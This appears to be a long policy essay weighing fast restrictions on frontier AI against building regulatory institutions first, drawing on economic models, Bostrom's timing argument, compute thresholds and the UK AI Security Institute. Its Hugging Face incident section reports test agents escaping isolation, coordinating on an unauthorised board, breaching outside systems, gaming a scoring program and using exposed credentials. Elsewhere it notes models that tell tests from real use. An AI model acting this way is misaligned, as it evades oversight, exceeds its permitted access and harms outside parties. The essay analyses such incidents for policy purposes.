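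In the example, full adoption is best up to a 15 per cent chance of harm. Above that, the regulator should allow adoption in only part of the economy, and that part shrinks as the chance of harm rises. It is half the economy at a 25 per cent chance and about 41 per cent of the economy at a 28.6 per cent chance. Above 28.6 per cent, the regulator should allow no adoption. The last column of the table shows what changes if the regulator would learn the truth by waiting, without allowing any use.

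| Chance of harm | Reversible, learning by use | Irreversible, learning by use | Irreversible, learning by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt fully |
| 15% to 29% | Adopt fully | Adopt in part | Wait, then adopt if safe |
| 29% to 39% | Adopt fully | Do not adopt | Wait, then adopt if safe |
| Above 39% | Do not adopt | Do not adopt | Wait, then adopt if safe |

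The 2024 draft's formula for the reversible-adoption limit contains d − δb, but the draft's payoffs imply d + δb. The printed formula would put the limit in this example at 61 per cent, but full adoption is already worth −0.55 at a 50 per cent chance of harm. The draft also allows partial adoption up to 33 per cent, although above 28.6 per cent the regulator does better by not adopting. Anyone using the formulas should check them against the published article, Gans (2025), which reaches the same general conclusion.

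*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, told general readers that there is "no reason to delay" if harm appears only in use, but this is true only when adoption is reversible. When adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is between 15 and 25 per cent, a regulator who can learn should hold part of the economy back, while one who cannot learn would adopt fully.

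In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) argues for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. His model gives this only limited support. If adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is 28 per cent, a trial covering less than about 14 per cent of the economy can't change the decision, because the regulator would still be too worried to expand even if no harm appeared. The best first step covers 42 per cent of the economy, which is not a small experiment. But these figures depend on the assumption that a trial covering 1 per cent of the economy has only a 1 per cent chance of detecting harm. Researchers who closely followed a few hundred schools could probably detect harm much more reliably, which would make the case for small experiments much stronger.

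### Speed limits

Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans all assume that the regulator sees all the evidence there is. AI companies usually know more about their models than the government does, and may have little reason to share what they know. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) therefore look for the rule that performs best in the worst case, whatever the company may be learning in private.

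In the worst case Koh and Sanguanmoo find, a company becomes falsely confident because nothing has gone wrong yet. Each quiet month makes it slightly more optimistic, so it keeps developing its technology. A regulator with the same information would stop, because it also counts the harm to everyone else. They show that under a tax that rises steadily with development, there is no limit to how bad the result can be in this case. They recommend a fixed cap on development instead, with no extra charge for each step below it. A company that gets bad news can still stop earlier, but it must stop once it reaches the cap, however confident it is. If the regulator also learns, it should move the cap as its own beliefs change.

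*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning, since information comes both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. In its model, a company chooses how far to scale up its technology at each date and can never scale it back down. Some side effects may come to light only after the technology has been in wide use for long enough.

They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may have advanced by each date. The regulator can adjust the cap in response to new information but can never use it to make the company undo what it has already done. To set the cap, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the company with only its own information.

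The first theorem is that the adaptive speed limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company learns in private and however much it undercounts the harm or overcounts the gains. In the model, the company is always at least as willing to take risks as society is. If it goes slower than the limit, it must have a reason that society would share, so the regulator has no need to tax or push it. The second theorem is that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace. A government could therefore keep to the limit without binding itself in advance, as long as the regulator's goals stay the same, but an election can change them.

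Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower scaling gives people time to build institutions and develop technical protections. They suggest modeling this by letting a dangerous technology become safe at some rate over time. The rate is no higher, and may be lower, when the technology is already in wide use. Waiting then lets people both learn about the danger and reduce it. Here the models come closest to combining fast action with institution-building, because an early limit protects people while the government prepares. But Koh and Sanguanmoo take the rate as given. If officials do nothing with the time, the rate is zero and waiting only lets people learn about the danger.

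They also write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, since more powerful systems "have not caused significant harm" and continued scaling has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026. By December AP was reporting that frontier models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, so the first reason now looks weaker. Their own 2024 paper gives another reason for caution, which is that a period without disasters produces false confidence when the possible harm is rare and extreme.

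### What people do with the time

In the models above, people learn whether a danger is real. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not Joshua Gans), assumes that the danger is real and asks whether people can learn to prevent it in time.

Proposals for slowing frontier AI often include both a limit on the monthly risk of irreversibly losing human control over AI and a deadline, so that the leading developer is not delayed long enough for a rival to overtake it. Whether a government can meet both depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

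Gan takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the most dangerous period of development lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Competition with a rival leaves room for a year's delay, which makes 30 months in all. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so researchers have to halve its risk 5.8 times. If the developer gives all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is about 17 months, well within the limit. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can ensure both that the risk stays under the ceiling and that development finishes within 30 months.

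A plan that definitely works needs a productivity of at least 0.69. Under this plan, the developer spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats its normal development schedule. By then, that schedule takes up a much smaller share of its growing computing power, and the rest goes to safety. At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have had over five years. Gan leaves open whether any plan would work at a productivity between 0.57 and 0.69.

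Slowing down can also increase the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, a slower developer operates each dangerous model for longer. In that case, one rule in the scenario, which limits research on new capabilities to 7.7 per cent of computing power, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Timing matters even when the research works. With an ordinary amount of safety research, a pause at the start of the period lowers the risk, but one that begins after about month 16 raises it because the current model is already dangerous by then.

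These figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that put the risk at between 5 and 10 per cent, though the questions differ. When Gan repeats the calculation with lower risks, the required productivity stays the same, but only because the ceiling falls along with the risk. By simple scaling, a 10 per cent risk with the original ceiling would require about two halvings instead of 5.8. The ceiling of about 4.9 per cent a month for the whole industry is also looser than it sounds, because a developer that stayed exactly at it for 30 months would run a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe.

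### Which assumption fits which harm

If a bank wants to use an AI model to judge loan applications, regulators can learn about bias by waiting while auditors run thousands of old or invented applications through the model and compare the results for different groups. Gans points out, however, that laboratory tests find direct effects but miss those that appear once people change their behaviour. If every bank buys the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejects cannot get a loan from another bank, and a test of one bank's system would not show this. The bank can usually return to its old method, so this example fits the reversible case fairly well, provided that somebody keeps checking the model's decisions.

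*AI harms and adoption* (Economic Policy) gives the replacement of workers as another harm that is hard to assess without real deployment. Damage to learning in schools is even harder to assess, since it may show only after years of use, when schools already depend on AI and can't easily stop using it. Schools best fit the case where harm is irreversible and regulators learn by allowing use. That case suggests letting some schools adopt AI while keeping others able to teach without it.

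Testing can answer a different set of questions about cyberattacks. Testers can give a model copies of real systems on a closed network and see whether it breaks in. Comparing Fable with other public models could have settled much of the June 2026 dispute over its jailbreak without giving any new customers access. But laboratory tests cannot reveal what criminals would choose to attack. Keeping a model restricted also gives software companies time to repair flaws. Koh and Sanguanmoo's addition, in which time reduces the danger, describes this well.

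A regulator can also allow limited use under supervision when tests can partly reveal the harms. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a trial in a sandbox, a controlled setting with few users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the product or withdraw it. In their model, this approach gives the best result for society, while a tax does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them believes.

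Loss of control fits neither the assumption that regulators learn by waiting nor the assumption that they learn by allowing use. Gans says that worries about catastrophe mostly concern artificial general intelligence, not the prediction systems he has in mind. In his model, the regulator learns from the first period and acts in the second, but there may be no second period if the first clear sign of trouble is the catastrophe. Waiting alone doesn't help much. People learn little about strong models from years without incidents involving weak ones, and a system that behaved well only while people were testing it would pass the tests. Gans's deliberate safety research is a better fit, together with increases in capability small enough for people to study one before allowing the next. Even that works only if danger grows gradually enough for people to learn something about the later increases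 from the early ones.

### Rivals, mistakes and missing warnings

Most of these models have one regulator whose rules bind everyone relevant. Gan includes a rival only as a deadline, and the rival never reacts to the leader. If one country holds a system back while another releases it, the cautious country may learn from the other's experience, which makes waiting more informative than in the models. But it may also suffer an attack by a system it banned, so its restraint protects it less.

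The regulators in these models can be ignorant, but they draw the right conclusions from what they know. Real officials may not, and both underestimating and overestimating the risk can lead to large losses. In the example with irreversible adoption, if the evidence supports a 50 per cent chance of harm and the regulator puts it at 20 per cent, it will allow adoption in about two thirds of the economy, at an expected loss of 1.3. If the evidence supports 5 per cent and the regulator puts it at 30 per cent, it will forbid the technology and give up an expected gain of 1.5. Gans also assumes that every report of harm is true, so his regulator never withdraws a good product because of a false alarm. Koh and Sanguanmoo recognise that expertise is important when a cap changes with the regulator's beliefs. They leave it to democratic debate to settle where to set the limits, who should decide and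 how to enforce them.

Some harms may give no usable warning. Gans assumes that full use always reveals harm within one period. If full use reveals harm only half the time, the limit for reversible adoption in the example falls from 39 per cent to 30. If it never does, the limit is 25 per cent, the same as for a regulator who cannot learn at all. The technology is still reversible, but the regulator cannot know that it should be withdrawn.

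## The argument for fast action

Supporters of fast action seldom set out their whole case in one place. Put together, it needs five premises:

1. Some plausible AI harms are irreversible.
2. They could arrive before competent institutions exist.
3. They may give no usable warning, so trial and error would fail.
4. Measures available now would lower the risk.
5. Those measures would cost less than the risk they remove.

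All five have to hold. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous can still oppose a pause because they expect it to fail or to cause more deaths than it prevents.

### Harms that nobody could undo

The best evidence for premise 1 comes from biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Deaths from such a weapon would be irreversible, and so would the model's release if its developer had published the weights. In November 2026, a House of Commons committee found ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including limited protection against irreversible model releases, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons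 Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

Some people who build AI expect far worse. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Both know AI models well, but that does not mean they know whether a society could recover from an attack by one.

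An argument that AI could cause human extinction has to explain how a harm starts, how it spreads, why nobody stops it and why the survivors cannot recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence for one of these steps does not support the others. People live far apart and in different conditions, so some could probably adapt even after a global disaster. Many of the extinction scenarios also depend on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated.

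Premise 1 is therefore easy to accept for mass deaths and published weights, but much more conjectural for extinction. It requires only that the harm be plausible, whereas Premise 5 depends on a probability that nobody has measured.

### Capability growth and the time legislation takes

Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. One measure of this improvement is the length of the longest software tasks that AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision, complete 80 per cent of the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. The 2026 report put it at about half an hour and said it had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown about 29-fold in the 34 months that Thune and Klobuchar had spent on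 their AI safety bill by September 2026.

The report used evidence from before December 2025, and growth now looks faster. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months. Diplomacy is slow by this standard. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes governments will agree at a summit of the G20 group of large economies in November 2027. If the faster trend holds, AI will be able to complete tasks about seven times as long by then.

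Burnham told MPs that the institute believes AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though it is not certain. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, therefore spends much less than Britain on testing their models.

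Forecasters disagree about whether these trends will continue. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study that asked how likely AI was, within a few years, to make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction. Estimates rose to 18 per cent on the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, considered it plausible that progress to 2030 would stall, slow, continue or accelerate. Its scenarios range from AI that still needs a lot of human help and is unreliable at tasks that take people hours, to AI that matches or surpasses people across cognitive work. The growth measured in 2026 counts against an early stall, but it does not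 show which of the other three scenarios is right.

Premise 2 is only that harm *could* arrive first, so even the superforecasters' 8 per cent gives it some support. A better objection is that growing capability does not show when any harm will occur. The software tasks are tidier than real work, and organisations can be slow to use what AI can do. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems for healthcare often take three to five years to come into wide use after matching human accuracy, because hospitals need regulatory approval and doctors need training. That delay gives institutions some time to prepare for harms that spread through hospitals or schools.

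Criminals can use AI tools without waiting for regulatory approval. Burnham said that such tools had enabled a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which took some services offline. He also said that Britain's cybersecurity agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Investigators have not established who attacked the department, and the reported damage seems repairable. But premise 2 is more convincing for misuse and loss of control than for harms that depend on slow adoption.

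### The Hugging Face incident

Trial and error works when the first errors are small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that the first errors with AI may not be like this, because harms can appear as suddenly as capabilities. His example is a model that failed completely at logic and mathematics questions, then became almost perfect when its developers just trained it for longer. He wants regulators to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious, noting that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are. But they report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release could miss a dangerous capability.

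The largest real case so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks in an environment it believed was closed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack that broke into the systems that run Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

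The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it moved to contain them that day. OpenAI's later review found that the models had also used exposed credentials on other public services, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts.

Critics of premise 3 can point out that this incident was a warning and that people acted on it. The victim noticed within days, and OpenAI contained the agents. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic checked its own cyber tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations. It attributed this to a misunderstanding with the company that helped run the tests, which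 had left the models with internet access. US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced a bill on the control of AI agents, according to WLRN. Much safety regulation has developed this way, in response to serious but recoverable accidents.

Other details favour premise 3. OpenAI was running the test but learned of the attack only after the victim raised the alarm. According to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026), Anthropic's breaches went back to April, and the company found them only when it searched more than three months later. Both companies were slow to notice what their models were doing, even during tests meant to reveal it. Mondaq also cites research by the AI Security Institute suggesting that more capable models may break the rules of a task in ways that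 are harder to detect and more damaging.

Amodei thinks the damage would have been catastrophic if the agents had been equally misaligned but more capable. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, and possibly do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's worry, and he gives no calculation that outsiders could check. Even so, the containment of this attack is weak evidence that people could contain a much more capable one.

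The incident refutes the claim that loss of control would come without any warning. It is still consistent with a weaker version of premise 3, in which warnings come late and their usefulness depends on how quickly people respond. The companies responded within weeks, but Congress did not. More than 100 Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the pre-election recess so that the House could work on AI safeguards, but he sent members home, which probably delayed any law until 2027. Greg Jensen, the chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, told Bloomberg that governments would do nothing until AI started killing people, according to Common Dreams. If he is right, governments will not act on even a clear warning unless people have died.

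### Demands for proof

Governments often want stronger evidence before they act, and collecting it takes time. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that good policy needs evidence, but they object to a standard of proof so high that governments systematically neglect the risks hardest to study. They point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for more evidence helped to play down the danger, delay regulation and protect the industries.

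By 1965, the tobacco industry was disputing strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, so the comparison has limits. The history of tobacco is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more proof, but it does not prove that AI will be catastrophic.

The question of who can produce the evidence does carry over. Bengio and colleagues note that developers use more capable models internally than the ones they sell. A government that waits for outsiders to prove a danger may be waiting for people who have no access to the evidence. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 ways to do it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, similarly proposes requiring AI researchers to post information about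 their training runs in a public database, so that academics, auditors and rival companies could watch for problems. Rules like these also count as fast action because they bind companies soon, and they are useful even if the danger turns out to be small.

### Pauses and bans

Many campaigners want stronger measures than disclosure. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks the United States to lead in creating an international regulator to deliberately slow AI development. The letter has wide support among people in the industry, but President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Burnham's proposed compact is the closest to an official response, and it does not include a slowdown. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would have governments agree to keep people in control of AI, make developers open about risks, let independent experts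 check how developers manage those risks, and ensure AI benefits the public.

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that investment in safety is no longer enough and that companies must also improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) sets out his three steps: place independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace across the industry, and cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match it. An evaluator with an employee's access may find a problem sooner, but that alone does not slow development. A slowdown depends on coordination, which no company can achieve alone. In November Amodei published a second part, with principles for legislation that included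 testing, audits and measures to manage the pace of frontier development.

The bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on other advanced AI development and a new federal agency. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could force companies to close. Under the House version, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system until the new agency was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

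The sponsors introduced the bill in both chambers in late September, and both versions went to committee. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, but TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to reintroduce the proposal in the next one. Trump could still veto it, and one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licences for new models.

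In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and to monitor and restrict its "precursors", the resources that developers could use to build it. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further without the government's backing, since bills from individual members rarely become law.

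Both bans have little chance of passing soon, so neither is available now, and that alone puts premise 4 in doubt. Even if legislators passed them, a pause would lower the risk only if people used the time to make AI safer, as Li Gan showed with a model of safety research. A rule against modifying or fine-tuning advanced systems could stop researchers from retraining a model to remove a dangerous behaviour, so the American bill would need a clear exception for safety work. The bill's pause could also last much longer than its supporters intend if the Senate refused to confirm the new department's leaders or Congress refused to fund its staff.

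The scope of the bans is also unclear. Sanders and Casar include any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Bengio and colleagues report that leading models match or exceed experts in standardised tests of law, chemistry and other subjects, but still fail at some simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture. A court might therefore have to decide whether a model already on sale was illegal.

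Sobel's bill instead defines superintelligence by its ability to damage national security by displacing or subverting the human authorities. This definition is closer to what people fear, but regulators would have to recognise the ability before anyone had used it, and current tests are not reliable enough for that. The bill's effect would depend largely on which precursors ministers chose to restrict.

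### How long a compute threshold lasts

Legislators can avoid arguments about what counts as intelligence by regulating something easier to measure. The pause in the House bill would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Before starting a training run, developers know roughly how much computing power it will need, so they would know whether the law applied.

The usual objection to such thresholds is that they soon stop covering the models they were meant to cover. According to Bengio and colleagues, better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. After three years, developers could match a model trained at the threshold with 8 to 216 times less computing power, and the law would not apply to them. Developers can also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers a question,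 which a training threshold does not count. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 performs better on a range of tests, so ranking the two by training compute would probably put the weaker model first.

Gains in training efficiency matter more the longer the limit has to work. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs have exceeded 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the House bill. If efficiency doubled every year, developers could train an equally capable model below the threshold after about three years and four months. If it rose sixfold every year, they could do so after a little over 15 months. Using more computing power when running the model would shorten both periods. A threshold could therefore support a pause of some months, but not a permanent ban unless somebody kept revising it. The House bill lets the head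 of the new department adjust the threshold each year, which requires the kind of expert staff that institution-builders want to hire first.

Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. A threshold written into a statute could remain in force long after it stopped covering the right models, because Congress can be as slow to amend a law as to pass one. But this does not show that a crude limit would fail from the start. Premise 4 is fairly strong for short limits that leave room for safety research, and much weaker for permanent bans.

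### The deaths that delay would cause

Fast action has economic costs. The Commons committee calculated from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. A pause on frontier development would sacrifice only part of such gains, because firms could keep using existing models. People may also die because AI development is delayed, which is a more serious challenge to premise 5.

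About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts his argument from this possibility in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the comparison between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play are safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during an operation but will die without one.

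In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, their death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching it now gives each person (1 − p) × 1,400 expected years, where p is the probability of disaster. This is more than 40 years if p is below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

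Governments can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. The table gives some of the delays that Bostrom calculates for people who value each future year equally.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
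| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

His assumptions imply a simple rule for when to stop waiting. A further delay is worthwhile as long as

yearly fall in p > m × [(1 − p) − L₀/L₁]

Here m is the chance that a person dies during a year of waiting, L₀ is life expectancy without superintelligence, and L₁ is life expectancy if it goes well. The right side is the loss from delay, since someone who dies while waiting loses the chance of a much longer life. If remaining life expectancy is 40 years and the death rate is constant, m is 2.5 per cent. At that rate, when the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, a year's delay must lower the risk by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

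That death rate is too high for judging a short pause, because most people with 40 years left are in little danger of dying within the next year. The world has about 8.2 billion people and 170,000 die each day, which is only about 0.75 per cent of the population a year. At the actual rate, a year's delay has to reduce the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile, so the case for a short pause is considerably stronger than the table suggests.

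The benefits are also uncertain. If success added 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360, a year's delay would be worthwhile even at Bostrom's higher death rate, provided it cut the risk by a third of a percentage point. People may also value distant years less than near ones. When Bostrom discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, the best delay at a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent yearly progress rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. He acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

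Bostrom therefore supports some pauses. Under many of his assumptions, he recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers have the actual system to study. Sanders and Casar would stop training much earlier. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If safety research makes no progress, people die during the delay and the launch is no safer afterwards.

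The main reply to Bostrom is that he counts only people who are alive now and, as he says, deliberately leaves out future generations. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom himself calculated that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On that view, the deaths during a pause of some years are terrible but far outweighed if the pause makes extinction even slightly less likely. People who think nobody is harmed by never being born will reject the calculation, and a government cannot settle that dispute before it sets its policy on AI.

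Counting the interests of future generations supports a long delay more strongly than it supports a permanent ban. Bostrom expects superintelligence to reduce other threats to humanity, such as engineered diseases, and a ban would deny future generations that protection too.

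## The argument for building institutions first

Every measure that supporters of fast action propose, from a short hold to a permanent ban, needs people to run it. Somebody has to decide which models it covers, notice when a company breaks it and change it as the technology changes. The case for building institutions first starts from this need, and it also has five premises:

1. A rule protects people only if someone can apply, enforce and revise it.
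2. That ability accumulates slowly, and nobody can improvise it in a crisis.
3. Early rules written without it tend to be brittle, or to serve the companies they should restrain.
4. Many AI harms build up over years and need continuous oversight.
5. Hasty rules use up effort that lasting ones need.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are good reasons to start building institutions now, but a government can hire staff and impose a crude limit in the same month. Anyone who wants institutions *first* also has to show that early rules do damage, either because they are bad or because they use up effort.

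### Rules that nobody can apply

The American legal academics Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that lawmakers who demand audits and disclosures without paying for people who can judge them get only the appearance of oversight. Their example is the environmental impact statement, a study that American agencies complete before a major project. An average statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and a government watchdog found little information on what such analyses cost or achieve.

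The example is weaker than it looks, because officials may understand these studies even though nobody has measured their benefit. Breyer, whose opinion concerned the same law, thought the study could change a decision if it came early enough.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, supports the premise better. It assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Most do relatively well on having institutions, but worse on technical evaluation, verifying what companies do and holding them to account. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relies on public information and may miss what governments do privately, but it suggests that setting up an institution is easier than giving it the ability to check a company's claims.

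The best objection to premise 1 is that some rules take hardly any capacity to enforce. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's June directive the same day, without an inspection. Institution-builders can reply that the department still needed expertise to know whether it had stopped the right models and when they could safely go back on sale. Premise 1 therefore holds for any rule that has to last or to distinguish between models, but it is much less convincing for a hold of a few weeks on a single product.

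### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in November 2023, is a good test of how long expertise takes to build. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge the institute's first three years highly effective. It found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, and recruited leading technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, and several use Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models.

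By May 2026 AISI was publishing results that governments could not easily have found elsewhere. It tests whether models can attack "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks built for practice. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview only a month earlier, so a licence based on a single test at launch would already have been out of date.

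AISI also revised its estimate of how quickly AI's ability at cyber tasks was doubling, from every 8 months in November 2025 to every 4.7 months by May, and the newest models were ahead even of that trend. Over two years, the first rate implies an eightfold increase and the second about a 34-fold increase, so a law that relied on the November estimate would soon have badly underestimated AI's abilities. Shah adds that the tests probably understate what the models can do. AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes, and found that performance could improve with a larger allowance.

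Critics of premise 2 can cite this record. A government with money and political backing built a respected testing body in about two and a half years, which is fast for public administration. Institution-builders can answer that a capability that doubles every 4.7 months doubles about six times in that period. A country that started hiring on the day of a crisis would be far too late to deal with it.

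Britain's legal authority over AI has grown much more slowly than its expertise, though people who argue for building institutions first often speak as if expertise were the slower of the two to develop. Three years after AISI opened, no law requires a company to give it a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the public testers disagree about whether a model is safe.

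#### When Anthropic kept a model back

The weakness became visible in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a group of approved partners, with looser safeguards than its public models. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that the company let similar American organisations test the model but not AISI. Anthropic had never before excluded AISI from its pre-release testing.

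Accounts of the reason differ. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the company acted because Washington had asked American developers to keep new models from AISI. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* adds that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems first, but also quotes Anthropic's explanation that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations".

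A British official confirmed the American request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models with AISI early, and LBC attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

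Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, measured from the first press report of the request to the report of the reversal. The damage was more lasting for Mythos 5.1, which had been in use for almost six weeks by 11 October. No later change of policy could allow AISI to test it before release.

Nobody has shown that this led to an attack or an accident. Britain lost information and learned that a foreign government could cut off its best source with a request. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models. It had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release.

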